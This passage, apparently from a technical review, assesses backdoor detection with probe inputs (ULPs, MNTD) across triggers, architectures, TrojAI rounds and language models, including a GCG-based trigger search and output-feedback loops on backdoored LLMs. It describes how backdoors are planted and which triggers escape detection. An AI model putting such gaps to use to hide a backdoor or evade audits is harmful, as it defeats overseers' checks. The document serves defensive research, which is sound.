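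This is encouraging, but a defender faces a harder problem. Kolouri and colleagues repeated the whole procedure at each ratio, so the training models were apparently as lightly poisoned as the test models. A defender does not know the attacker's ratio and may have to use patterns from heavily poisoned training models on a lightly poisoned network. The experiment also covers only MNIST, the easiest of the four datasets.

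Attackers can also poison well below 1% of the training data, as in the face-recognition attack with about 50 poisoned images among 600,000. HTell's test with random vectors missed more backdoors when less of the data was poisoned, and the same could happen with probe images.

Changing the patch size had a clearer effect. Kolouri and colleagues optimised five patterns on sign classifiers with 7×7 patches and tested them on networks with 5×5 patches, which gave an AUC of 0.83. Optimising on 5×5 patches and testing on 7×7 gave 0.80. When the sizes matched, five patterns had reached 0.88 on VGG-type networks and 0.96 on ResNet-type networks. They do not say which type they used for the size test, so the drop in AUC is between 0.05 and 0.16.

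In practice, the loss may be larger than these numbers suggest. Suppose that the scores of clean and poisoned models follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the defender accepts false alarms on 5% of clean models. The share of poisoned models that the detector catches is then

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{2}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUC}) - 1.645\big)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. This gives the following conversions:

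| AUC | Poisoned models caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 80% |
| 0.88 | 51% |
| 0.83 | 38% |
| 0.80 | 32% |

These figures are only a guide, because they assume that scores follow bell curves and real scores may not. A detector with an AUC of 0.83 would probably miss more than half of the backdoors at a tolerable rate of false alarms. An obvious remedy is to vary the patch size in the models used to train the detector, as MNTD does.

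### MNTD on attacks like those in its training

Xu and colleagues began with attackers whose triggers came from nearly the same distribution as the defender's. The attackers used small opaque patches or faint patterns over the whole input, with random values, positions and target classes. As with ULPs, the triggers were new but of the same kinds used in training, though they varied much more than the ULP triggers did.

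For each attack, Xu and colleagues compared 256 poisoned networks with 256 clean ones. The table gives the AUC of the main version, which trains on clean and poisoned models, and the one-class version, which trains only on clean models.

| Task | Trigger | Main version | One-class version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Patch | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blended | 1.00 | 0.50 or less |
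| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Patch | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blended | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Speech commands | Short segment | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Speech commands | Blended | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Electricity records | Short segment | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Electricity records | Blended | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | One or two added words | 0.89 | 0.50 or less |

The main version has an average AUC of just over 0.97. Its weakest results are on film reviews and CIFAR-10 patches. An AUC of 0.92 means catching about 63% of the poisoned models at a 5% false-alarm rate, by the same conversion as before.

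The attackers poisoned their training data as heavily as the defender did, so the results do not show how well MNTD would detect backdoors planted with far fewer stamped examples.

### New shapes

Xu and colleagues then tried triggers that their recipe for training models could not produce. On images, they used five large shapes filled with random pixel values and a trigger made of four pixels, one in each corner. The first row repeats the small-square results for comparison.

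| Trigger | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Small square, as in training | 0.998 | 0.920 |
| Apple | 0.967 | 0.894 |
| Shapes in the corners | 0.987 | 0.931 |
| Diagonal | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Heart | 0.990 | 0.938 |
| Watermark | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| One pixel in each corner | 1.000 | 0.970 |

MNTD detected the new shapes about as well as the small squares, and often better on CIFAR-10. With 256 networks in each group, chance can easily move an AUC of about 0.92 by 0.01 or more, so the smaller differences mean little.

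The large, opaque test shapes partly resembled the triggers MNTD had trained on, which were either small and opaque or large and faint.

MNTD also detected scattered triggers in other kinds of data. For electricity records, the trigger set consumption between 9 and 10 in the morning to zero on every weekday, and MNTD separated the backdoored networks from the clean ones perfectly. For film reviews, the trigger was the word "yes" at the beginning and "oh" at the end, and MNTD's AUC was 0.94. For speech, the trigger was spread over several parts of a clip, and the AUC was 0.93. The film-review AUC is higher than the one for ordinary added words, so a new kind of trigger is not necessarily harder to detect.

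### New goals and new ways of planting a backdoor

All the training models had a single target class, but MNTD also detected all-to-all attacks, in which each class has its own wrong answer. It reached an AUC of 0.9995 on MNIST, 0.986 on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 on electricity records. The electricity task has only two classes, so the attack swaps them. Xu and colleagues could not plant working all-to-all backdoors in the speech and film-review networks.

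On CIFAR-10, MNTD detected all-to-all attacks better than single-target patches (0.92), possibly because the network has to learn a separate wrong answer for each of the ten classes, which may alter it more. Whatever the reason, the meta-classifier, unlike the main version of HTell, cannot be relying only on one class with unusually high scores.

Xu and colleagues also tested two attacks that do not plant the backdoor by poisoning the original training set. A **parameter attack** starts from a finished network:

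1. The attacker chooses the shape and position of a patch and uses the network's gradients to find effective pixel values for it.
2. The attacker reconstructs substitute inputs from the network, without access to its training data.
3. The attacker adds the patch to these inputs and retrains the network to give the target class.

A **latent attack** leaves a backdoor that has no effect until the user fine-tunes the network for their own task. The attacker includes that task in the training, generates a trigger, plants the backdoor, and then removes the traces of the task from the network.

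| Attack | AUC on MNIST | AUC on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter attack | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Latent attack | 0.991 | 0.928 |

For the latent attack, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on the user's task before applying MNTD. The result therefore applies to a backdoor that is already active and does not show that a model marketplace could find the backdoor while it is still dormant.

The attackers in these tests did not use the defender's procedure for poisoning models, so the high scores make it less likely that MNTD detects only by-products of that procedure. But both attacks still involve training on images with a false label, so MNTD could still be detecting by-products of that training.

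The triggers varied less than the attacks did. Every test used one fixed pattern in a fixed place. The parameter attack on MNIST used a 4×4-pixel patch, which is within the range of sizes in the training models. The patch on CIFAR-10 was larger, at 8×8. None of the tests used a trigger that moves pixels or changes from one image to the next.

### Training on clean models alone

The one-class version of MNTD needs the fewest assumptions about triggers. It learns only what clean networks look like, which would be enough if every backdoor made a network clearly abnormal.

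The results do not support that hope. Besides the two failures in the table for familiar attacks, the one-class version was at chance or below on parameter attacks for both image datasets and on latent attacks for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it did well on all-to-all attacks (AUC 0.97) and latent attacks (0.99). Xu and colleagues report its AUC for 16 combinations of task and attack, and it was above 0.9 in five and at or below 0.5 in five. The main version did at least as well in all 16.

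For MNIST, the one-class queries came to look like digits, with structure across the whole image. Xu and colleagues suggest that queries tuned to fit clean models end up resembling ordinary inputs. A backdoored network behaves normally on ordinary inputs, so these queries are poor at exposing the backdoor.

The main version reliably detects unfamiliar attacks only if it has been trained on other backdoors. The triggers that the defender invents for this training do not have to match the attacker's.

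### Where later tests found gaps

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022) report the most detailed independent results by type of trigger in *MM-BD*. They ran MNTD's official code on CIFAR-10 networks with five trigger patterns. They tested each pattern in two settings, with the trigger affecting images from either a single source class or all classes except the target. They trained 30 networks for each combination of pattern and setting, and chose the threshold that worked best for MNTD.

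| Trigger | Caught, one source class | Caught, all source classes |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from the BadNets attack | 83% | 83% |
| Noisy patch blended into the image | 77% | 87% |
| Faint chessboard added to the whole image | 77% | 60% |
| Patch of a single colour | 30% | 30% |
| Change added to one pixel | 10% | 7% |

At the same threshold, MNTD wrongly flagged 27% of 30 clean networks, so its 30% detection rate on single-colour patches is no better than chance. It flagged networks with the one-pixel trigger less often than clean ones, apparently because the backdoor made them look cleaner.

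The result for BadNets patches is roughly in line with the original paper. If the scores followed a bell curve, an AUC of 0.92 would mean catching about 91% at this false-alarm rate. The observed 83% is lower, but with only 30 networks the gap could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues attribute these results to MNTD's design, which they say suits patches and blended triggers but not patterns added to an image. That explanation does not fit two of the five triggers. MNTD missed the single-colour patch, even though it is an ordinary patch, and caught most of the networks with the chessboard, which is an added pattern.

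The way MNTD draws its training triggers may explain the single-colour result better. The stamping formula allows any patch, but the defender picks each pixel value independently at random, so the patches are almost always speckled. Even for a grey 3×3 patch, the chance that all nine values fall within a range of 0.1 is about one in 12 million, and in colour it is far smaller. Single-colour patches are therefore practically absent from the training models. They are not unusual triggers, since *BadNets* used a yellow square on a stop sign. Adding such patches to the training models would be easy, but nobody appears to have tested whether this closes the gap.

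The one-pixel result is harder to explain. Xu and colleagues readily detected backdoors triggered by one pixel in each of the four corners, also on CIFAR-10. However, their attack replaced four pixels, while Wang and colleagues altered only one, and they used small convolutional networks rather than ResNet-18. Either difference could have affected detection.

MNTD's training models were all vulnerable to the trigger on images from every class. For most patterns in the table, it still detected source-specific backdoors about as well as all-to-one backdoors.

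### Triggers outside the stamping formula

Neither original paper tests warped or input-specific triggers, clean-label attacks, or triggers in feature space, such as a filter that changes the style of a whole picture. Wang and colleagues tested clean-label, warped and input-specific attacks, but only against their own detector.

Probes may be able to detect some of these backdoors. HTell detected most backdoors with warped and input-specific triggers, so those attacks leave broader changes in a network. Wang and colleagues also argue that input-specific triggers, although different in every image, share features once the network has processed them. Clean-label attacks may be harder to detect with a method that relies on side effects of false labels, because their labels are correct.

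Several authors are more pessimistic:

- *HaS-Nets* (2020) cautions that ULPs may miss triggers that lie outside the range of the training triggers.
- Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, note that MNTD depends heavily on how well the attack settings of its training models carry over to the actual attack.
- *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) makes a similar point, that MNTD needs training examples of various backdoors to detect unknown ones well.

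MNTD depends on its training examples, as the one-class results confirm, but it still detected large shapes and all-to-all attacks without having trained on either.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks Detection via Adaptive Adversarial Probe* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) goes further and states that both ULPs and MNTD fail on unforeseen attacks, but it tests neither. Its experiments do show that input-specific triggers are difficult for three other detectors, which search each suspect network for input changes that would reveal a backdoor. The table gives the highest AUC among the three.

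| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warped | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Input-specific | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

These figures don't show how well ULPs or MNTD would perform, because those methods work differently. But they suggest that a method could do well on warped triggers and still do poorly on input-specific ones, and that performance depends on the dataset as well as the trigger.

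Other studies found failures less related to the trigger's appearance. *LOTUS* (2024) reports a test on six networks built to evade detection, in which ULPs flagged one and MNTD flagged three.

How clean data is distributed among the classes can also affect detection. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) examines networks trained on long-tailed data, in which a few classes have most of the images. For each attack, it compared ten backdoored networks, one for each target class, with ten clean ones. MNTD did not separate them effectively for any attack. The paper suggests that MNTD may be unsuited to long-tailed data. This would make sense if uneven classes changed a network's responses in ways that resemble or hide a backdoor. Similarly, Wang and colleagues warn that their own detector might raise false alarms on networks with severely imbalanced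 training data.

### What "regardless of the trigger" means

ULPs detect backdoors "regardless of the trigger" only in a narrow sense. Five or ten patterns can detect backdoors with an AUC between 0.88 and 1.00 without the defender knowing the patch's pixels. This result applies to networks with the same task and architecture as the training models, and to source-specific backdoors with a small patch of the same size as those used in training. On traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, it also holds for source and target class pairs that no training model had.

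For MNTD, the claim extends further, to many fixed patterns of other sizes and shapes, faint patterns over the whole input, all-to-all attacks, and two ways of planting a backdoor that do not poison the original training set. The AUC for these attacks was between 0.89 and 1.00 in the original tests. The claim does not cover every fixed pattern, since MNTD missed single-colour patches and a one-pixel trigger in a later test. The original tests also give no evidence that it extends to warped, input-specific, feature-space or clean-label attacks.

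## Do the probes carry over to other architectures and datasets?

Most tests of unfamiliar triggers used suspect networks with the same task and architecture as the training models. A network from an unknown source may have a different architecture or sort images into different classes. Detection usually gets weaker on a different architecture but still works. If the number of classes changes, the test can't run unless the defender builds a new meta-classifier and, usually, new training models.

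### What has to match

Kolouri and colleagues call their approach agnostic to the architecture because a tester can feed the same probe inputs to a network of any depth or design and needs to read only its outputs. The term doesn't imply that the test works equally well on every design. The patent on ULPs, *System and method for detecting backdoor attacks in convolutional neural networks*, makes the narrower claim that the patterns can detect poisoning in "similar, yet different" architectures.

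The inputs and outputs must still mean the same thing in every network. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* lists this as a limitation of probing in general. Its example is a repository where each model has its own classes.

Suppose a defender has ten patterns and a linear meta-classifier for CIFAR-10. The score is $s = b + w^{\top} v$, where $v$ is the list of 100 logits, so $w$ has 100 weights. A traffic-sign network with 43 classes returns 430 logits for the same ten patterns, and the formula has no weights for the other 330. Using only the first 100 logits would give a meaningless score, because entries 11 to 20, which are responses to the second pattern on CIFAR-10, are still responses to the first pattern on traffic signs. Those 100 logits would also cover only two full patterns and 14 classes of the third. MNTD has the same problem, since its meta-classifier takes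 exactly $c \times k$ numbers for $c$ classes and $k$ queries.

Averaging over the patterns doesn't help, because it still leaves one number per class. A summary that works for any number of classes is the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how undecided the network is:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

The entropy of a response over $K$ classes is at most $\ln K$, or 2.30 for 10 classes and 3.76 for 43, so the defender would divide by $\ln K$ to put different datasets on the same scale. In the ProbeGen experiments, a predictor that used only the entropy of each response ranked networks by accuracy with a Kendall's τ of 0.877, compared with 0.932 for the full outputs. But entropy does not show which class gets the highest probability, which may matter for finding a backdoor. Neither ULPs nor MNTD uses such a summary.

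Two networks with the same number of classes may list them in different orders. If the weights for three classes are (1, 0, −1), a network with logits (4, 1, 0) scores 4. The same network with its classes listed in reverse returns (0, 1, 4) and scores −4. A tester who knows both orders can rearrange the outputs to match, but no rearrangement is correct if the classes themselves differ.

A difference in the scale of the logits is harder to notice. Doubling all of a network's logits leaves every predicted label unchanged but doubles $w^{\top} v$. With $b = -3$ and $w^{\top} v = 2$, the score is −1 and the probability of poisoning is 0.27. After doubling, the score is 1 and the probability is 0.73, so the verdict changes from clean to poisoned. Using class probabilities instead of logits reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a two-class network, logits of (2, 0) give the first class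 a probability of 0.88, and logits of (4, 0) give it 0.98. The defender could rescale each network's outputs to a common spread, much as Khilar rescaled weight changes to remove false alarms, but that might also remove part of the signal if backdoors affect the scale.

The pattern has to fit the network's input size. Enlarging a 32×32 pattern to 64×64 turns each pixel into a 2×2 block, so a detail the size of a 5×5 patch becomes 10×10. Even the smaller mismatch between 5×5 and 7×7 trigger patches weakened detection with ULPs.

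Preprocessing can distort a pattern too. Some networks take pixel values from 0 to 1, while others take values normalized by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a tester who skips normalization gives the network a pale, low-contrast version of the pattern, with the whole range from black to white squeezed into brightness values between 0.5 and 0.75. An online service may do the preprocessing itself but accept only ordinary image files. The objectives for ULPs and MNTD do not confine pixels to the range of such files, so the tester might have to clip the patterns, which would change the network's responses.

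### From one kind of sign classifier to another

Kolouri and colleagues tested new architectures on traffic signs, keeping the classes and image size the same. They optimised patterns on networks of one fixed design, either VGG-type (a plain stack of convolutional layers) or ResNet-type (with shortcuts that add a block's input to its output). They then trained new networks with a random depth and a random number of convolutional filters, including 300 clean and 300 poisoned networks of the VGG type and 200 of each of the ResNet type.

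The patterns transferred well to random networks of the same family. They also worked across the two families, VGG and ResNet, "albeit with some sensitivity loss". Sensitivity usually means the share of poisoned networks that a test catches, so a loss means more missed backdoors. On their project page, Kolouri and colleagues describe transfer between the two families as limited in both directions.

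How the layers connect thus seems to matter more than their number or width. Using dropout on the training models evidently did not make the patterns work equally well across architectures. The loss may also have occurred because the VGG-type sign classifiers began with a spatial transformer, a module that learns to shift, rotate or zoom the image before the convolutional layers process it. If the ResNet-type networks had no such module, the same pattern would have reached their convolutional layers in a different position or size.

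The experiment is large enough that chance has little effect on the result, but it covers only one dataset and two architecture families. A defender who does not know which family a suspect model belongs to could optimise the patterns on several families at once.

### MNTD on an architecture left out of training

Xu and colleagues used several architectures at once in their own test. The task was to tell dogs from cats in ImageNet photographs, with 20,000 training images. Because such networks are harder to train, they gave the defender 10% of the images instead of the usual 2%. They chose six architectures and left out one at a time:

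1. The defender trained clean and poisoned models of the other five architectures, and tuned the queries and the meta-classifier on them.
2. The attacker trained 32 networks of the architecture that was left out, 16 clean and 16 poisoned.
3. The defender scored those 32 networks.

The paper reports 640 training models in total but 64 for each of the five architectures, which would make only 320. The attacker and defender drew triggers from the same distribution, so the test measures the effect of a new architecture without the effect of a new kind of trigger.

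With 16 clean and 16 poisoned networks, the AUC is the fraction of the $16 \times 16 = 256$ clean-poisoned pairs in which the poisoned network scored higher. The table gives the number of such pairs, with a 95% range from a standard approximation.

| Architecture left out | Pairs in the right order | AUC | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 208 | 0.81 | 0.66–0.96 |
| ResNet-50 | 215 | 0.84 | 0.70–0.98 |
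| DenseNet-121 | 230 | 0.90 | 0.78–1.00 |
| DenseNet-169 | 210 | 0.82 | 0.67–0.97 |
| MobileNet v2 | 225 | 0.88 | 0.75–1.00 |
| GoogLeNet | 220 | 0.86 | 0.73–0.99 |

MNTD did better than chance on every architecture. With so few networks, a detector that guessed at random would typically score about 0.10 above or below 0.5, but even MNTD's lowest score was three times that far above 0.5. The six scores average 0.85, with an uncertainty range of roughly 0.80 to 0.91 if we treat them as independent.

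Thirty-two networks are too few to rank the architectures. The gap between the best and worst AUC is 0.09, smaller than the typical chance error in such a difference. Four of the architectures had a close relative among the training models, such as ResNet-50 when ResNet-18 was left out. Their average AUC was 0.84, against 0.87 for MobileNet and GoogLeNet, which had none. On the sign classifiers, by contrast, sharing a family with the training models clearly helped. The MNTD test is too small to contradict that result, and training on five architectures may have made any single relative less important.

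The test also cannot establish a usable alarm threshold. With 16 clean networks, a single false alarm is a rate of 6%, and a detector with no false alarms could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%. If the scores were normally distributed, an AUC of 0.85 would mean catching about 43% of the poisoned networks at a 5% false-alarm rate. That figure assumes a threshold set perfectly for the new architecture, but a defender would have to set it using the old ones.

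It is unclear how much of the loss comes from the change of architecture. MNTD's AUC averaged 0.97 on familiar attacks in other tasks, but it had 4,096 training models in those tasks. Xu and colleagues expect that more training models would improve the dog-and-cat results. They don't report a result for the same task with the suspect model's architecture included in training, which would separate the effect of architecture from that of the number of training models.

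They also suggest first identifying the architecture with a method like that of Oh and colleagues, who inferred design details from a network's outputs. The defender could then train models with that architecture. Each architecture would need its own set of training models, and misidentifying the architecture would lead the defender to train the wrong set.

### Training models built from substitute data

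A defender may also lack images from the suspect network's training dataset. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced the defender's small share of the original data with a similar public dataset. In place of MNIST, they used USPS, which has 7,291 training images of handwritten digits, and enlarged the images from 16×16 pixels to MNIST's 28×28. In place of CIFAR-10, they picked ten of the 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes by hand to match the ten labels, and shrank the images from 64×64 to 32×32. The suspect networks were the same as in their main tests.

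| Suspect networks | Trigger | AUC with original data | AUC with substitute data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Patch | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| MNIST | Blended | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 0.920 | 0.834 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 0.955 | 0.938 |

The drop is small except for patch triggers on CIFAR-10, where it is too large to be chance. By the bell-curve conversion, that drop would lower the share of backdoors caught at a 5% false-alarm rate from about 63% to 39%. The small drop for blended triggers on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance.

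The accuracy of the training models does not explain the pattern. On MNIST, switching to USPS reduced their accuracy from 95.1% to 81.6% but barely affected detection. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell only from 39.3% to 34.0%, yet patch detection worsened much more than detection on MNIST. Backdoors may be easier to detect on MNIST, since even random noise inputs were enough to identify heavily poisoned digit classifiers in the ULP experiments.

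These tests change the images but keep the task. The defender removed the main compatibility problems in advance by choosing classes with the same meaning, putting them in the same order and resizing the images. A substitute dataset is easy to find for digits and everyday objects, but there may be no public dataset with matching classes for a task such as recognising a rare disease in scans.

Neither original paper tests patterns from one task on another, such as CIFAR-10 patterns on traffic signs. Xu and colleagues state that the preparation has to be done once per task, after which a meta-classifier for MNIST can check any MNIST network in milliseconds. A marketplace with 100 tasks would therefore need 100 sets of training models. Even if each task took only about 14 hours, as MNIST does, the preparation would take 58 days on one graphics card.

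### Evidence from the TrojAI competitions

TrojAI's final report includes a larger test of whether detectors work on networks from a different collection. Reese and colleagues took the detectors that teams had submitted to three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each on the networks from the other two rounds. The teams used different techniques, so the results concern trained detectors in general rather than probe inputs.

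| Round of submission | Team | Networks from the same round | Networks from the other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Slight transfer to December, poor on February |
| August 2020 | SRI | Good | Slight transfer to both |
| December 2020 | ARM and UC San Diego | Good | Poor on both |
| December 2020 | SRI | A little worse than ARM and UC San Diego | A little better than ARM and UC San Diego |
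| December 2020 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Several detectors good on August, none on February |
| February 2021 | SRI | Good | Poor on both |
| February 2021 | Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers | Good | Some detectors good on August and reasonable on December |

Other teams did poorly even on their own round. The Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team made progress, as its later detectors also worked on networks from earlier rounds. But none of the three teams' December detectors transferred well to the February networks. Defenders face the same kind of test, because they receive the suspect network after the detector is finished.

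The comparison used cross-entropy rather than AUC, which may make the failures look somewhat worse than they are. If a detector gives a clean network a 99% probability of poisoning and a poisoned one 99.9%, it ranks them correctly, so its AUC is 1. But its average cross-entropy is 2.3, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving both networks 50%. Some of the detectors may therefore have kept part of their ability to rank networks even though their probabilities became badly wrong. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy can rate a more accurate detector below a less accurate one, and the competition later switched to AUC. Wrong probabilities are still a failure for a defender who uses a fixed threshold.

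The report also compares performance on three sets of networks from the February round: the published training set, a test set that the organisers kept private, and a holdout set. The first submission from the Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers team did poorly. The next three did very well on the training networks but poorly on the private ones, which suggests that they had overfitted to the training set. The following submission did worse on the training networks but better on the others, and it was the first to meet the target for the round. SRI's last submission also did worse on the training networks and better on the others. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not tailored their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

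A defender who tunes probe inputs can make the same mistake. Validating on networks drawn from the same population shows whether the probes have overfitted to individual networks, but not whether they depend on something all the defender's networks share, such as an architecture or a training recipe. Leaving out one architecture at a time, as in the dog-and-cat test, is a better check, and the defender could do the same with datasets and training recipes.

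No detector in the competition could transfer from one kind of task to another, such as from image classification to object detection. According to Reese and colleagues, adapting a technique to a new domain took the teams significant work.

### Vision transformers and downloaded models

The original tests of ULPs and MNTD on images used only convolutional networks, not vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and process them as a sequence. Moving from VGG to ResNet already made ULPs less sensitive, and transformers differ more from both than the two differ from each other.

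Results from related detectors suggest that the probes may not carry over to every architecture. HTell needed random vectors chosen to suit each architecture. In the experiment by Berta and colleagues, random noise was much less useful on a vision transformer than on a ResNet-18. Real test images separated backdoored from clean transformers perfectly, so the backdoors were detectable from the outputs when the inputs were suitable.

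Using modern networks as training models also takes a lot of compute. Tuning probes requires gradients through several networks at a time, and *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* estimates that this takes as many resources as training such a network. It names CLIP, which matches images with text, and the image generator Stable Diffusion as models that would need a new solution for probing with limited resources. For backdoor detection, the defender also has to train the clean and poisoned models. If training one network takes a day on one graphics card, training MNTD's standard set of 4,096 takes 11 years, and the reduced set of 256 that worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10 takes more than eight months.

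Models from public repositories combine all these difficulties. When the ProbeGen paper appeared in 2024, such repositories already held more than a million models with different classes, architectures and training histories. Realistic testing is also hard because nobody knows for certain which of these models are clean. If a detector flags a model, the tester cannot easily tell a false alarm from a real backdoor.

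One way around this would be to download models for the same task and plant backdoors in copies of them, for example by editing the weights. Each original and its copy would share an architecture and training history, so any difference in their scores would come from the backdoor or the edit. The originals' scores would show how much ordinary models vary and, if most of the originals are clean, how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

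## Can the method be applied to text and large language models?

Probe inputs have worked on text only for small classifiers. Xu and colleagues used MNTD to find backdoors in networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. No published work appears to tune a set of probes, together with a meta-classifier, over clean and poisoned large language models. These models take words instead of pixels, write replies of any length instead of scoring a few classes, and cost far more to train. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge that makes traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

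### Words cannot change in small steps

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. Gradient descent tunes a probe image by making its pixels slightly brighter or darker. It cannot adjust the text itself, because a word like "good" cannot be changed slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss.

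Xu and colleagues tuned the embeddings instead. Their review classifiers used a fixed, pretrained embedding layer to turn each word into a vector of 300 numbers, then passed the vectors to a small convolutional network. MNTD tunes these numbers as it would tune pixels. At test time, the defender skips the embedding layer and feeds the tuned vectors into the rest of the suspect network.

MNTD reached an AUC of 89.23% when the trigger was one or two added words. An older detector reached 95.70%, but it examines the training data, which this defender does not have. The two detectors in the comparison that need no training data could not handle the task. The defender had only about 190 reviews to train on, yet the clean training models were 72.6% accurate, close to the attacker's 74.7%. The pretrained embeddings probably made up for much of the missing data.

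The defender needs access to the suspect network's embedding layer, so they can run the test on a downloaded model but not through an online service that accepts only typed text.

A tuned vector may also match no word. A vocabulary of 20,000 words occupies only 20,000 points in a 300-dimensional space, and the optimisation can stop anywhere between them. Rounding each vector to the nearest word can destroy the signal. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0), "bad" has (0, 1), and a backdoor adds $4z_1z_2$ to a network's score. The backdoor adds 1 to the score for a probe at (0.5, 0.5) but nothing for either word.

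The network still computes an output for such a vector, so the measurement is valid, but the result depends on how the embedding layer orders its numbers. If a developer shuffles the 300 positions and rearranges the next layer's weights to match, the network gives the same output for every sentence but responds differently to the probe. A fixed embedding layer avoids this problem, but models from different developers do not share one.

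Trigger inversion for language models uses the same workaround, running gradient descent in embedding space, as *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) describes. *Finite Probes Suffice* proves that finitely many probes identify a stack of attention layers that lacks the other layers of a real transformer, and its proof also allows any vectors as probes.

A defender who needs real text can use gradients to choose tokens rather than to adjust them. Greedy coordinate gradient, a method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) ran it on backdoored language models for up to 300 rounds with batches of 256, or up to 76,800 candidates per model. Tuning one shared prompt over 1,000 models could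 take about 77 million runs.

This method and two variants of it never recovered a planted trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead. This result is discouraging for trigger inversion, but it is weak evidence about shared probes, which do not have to match the trigger.

### Replies have no short list of scores

A ten-class image classifier returns ten logits, while a generative language model returns a next-token score for every token in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, ten prompts produce a million scores per model, and another family of models has a different vocabulary. These scores may also reveal little about a backdoor, because one that inserts an error into the middle of a program need not change how the reply begins.

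The tester can restrict the reply to a few labels, as in one ToxScreen task where the model may answer only "safe" or "unsafe". For free text, Hughes and colleagues had another model grade each reply, for instance on whether it was strongly negative. Grading reduces any reply to a number, but the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as bad behaviour, and Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender knows the attacker's objective. ULPs and MNTD don't need this knowledge, because the meta-classifier learns which outputs indicate a backdoor.

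A defender could keep that advantage by fixing a list of possible replies and recording the probability each model assigns to each reply. Every model then has the same number of scores, whatever its vocabulary. The defender needs access to these probabilities and still has to choose replies that a backdoor would affect.

### What thousands of language models would cost

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) planted backdoors in six language models of 3 to 15 billion weights. They trained for ten passes over 2,000 examples and updated only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen base model.

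If an example averages 100 tokens, that makes 2 million tokens per model. Training an adapter takes roughly four operations per weight and token, two on the way forward and two on the way back, so a base model with $N$ weights needs about

$$4 \times N \times 2{,}000{,}000$$

operations. For 8 billion weights, this is $6.4 \times 10^{16}$, or 11 minutes on a graphics card that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second. Training all the weights from scratch takes about six operations per weight and token, and far more tokens. The table assumes a trillion.

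| Training model | Time for one | Time for 4,096 on one card |
|---|---|---|
| MNTD's digit classifier (measured) | 12 seconds | 14 hours |
| Adapter for a model with 8 billion weights | 11 minutes | 30 days |
| Adapter for a model with 70 billion weights | 93 minutes | 9 months |
| Model with 8 billion weights, from scratch | 15 years | 62,000 years |

The token count and the speed of the card are guesses, and either could be several times too high or too low. Even so, a well-funded defender could probably train thousands of adapters. MNTD trains thousands of small classifiers from scratch to build its detector, which nobody can do with large language models. Sharing a base model also saves storage, since 4,096 separate models with 8 billion weights each would take up about 66 terabytes.

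This saving limits the collection to backdoors added to one base model by fine-tuning. Each additional base model would need its own collection.

### Feeding a model's output back to it

Hasan and Hossain avoid training models. Their test sends an ordinary prompt such as "Tell me a joke", then sends the reply back as the next prompt. It repeats this for up to ten steps, stopping early if a reply contains a sign of the backdoor. Each step is a separate query with no conversation history.

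They poisoned the six models with prompts such as "show my login credentials", which the models learned to answer with the name of a type of attack. The test searched the replies for signs of the 11 attack types. They ran 20 starting prompts on each model and compared the loop with sending the same prompt ten times. The table shows how many of the 20 starting prompts raised an alarm.

| Model | Weights | Loop, backdoored | Same prompt, backdoored | Loop, clean |
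|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0 | 3 billion | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen-3 | 8 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 | 12 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loop exposed five of the six backdoored models. It succeeded on 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%), and 23 of its 25 alarms were correct (92.0%). Repetition succeeded on one combination. The clean version of Llama-3.2 raised more alarms than the backdoored one, which weakens the result for that model. Both false alarms came from harmless text about surveillance.

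Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed the false alarms. Hasan and Hossain found this by looking back at the same results, so it needs a fresh test.

Their argument against repetition is simple. If a prompt $p$ sets off the backdoor with probability $q(p)$, then $R$ independent attempts succeed with probability

$$1 - (1 - q(p))^R$$

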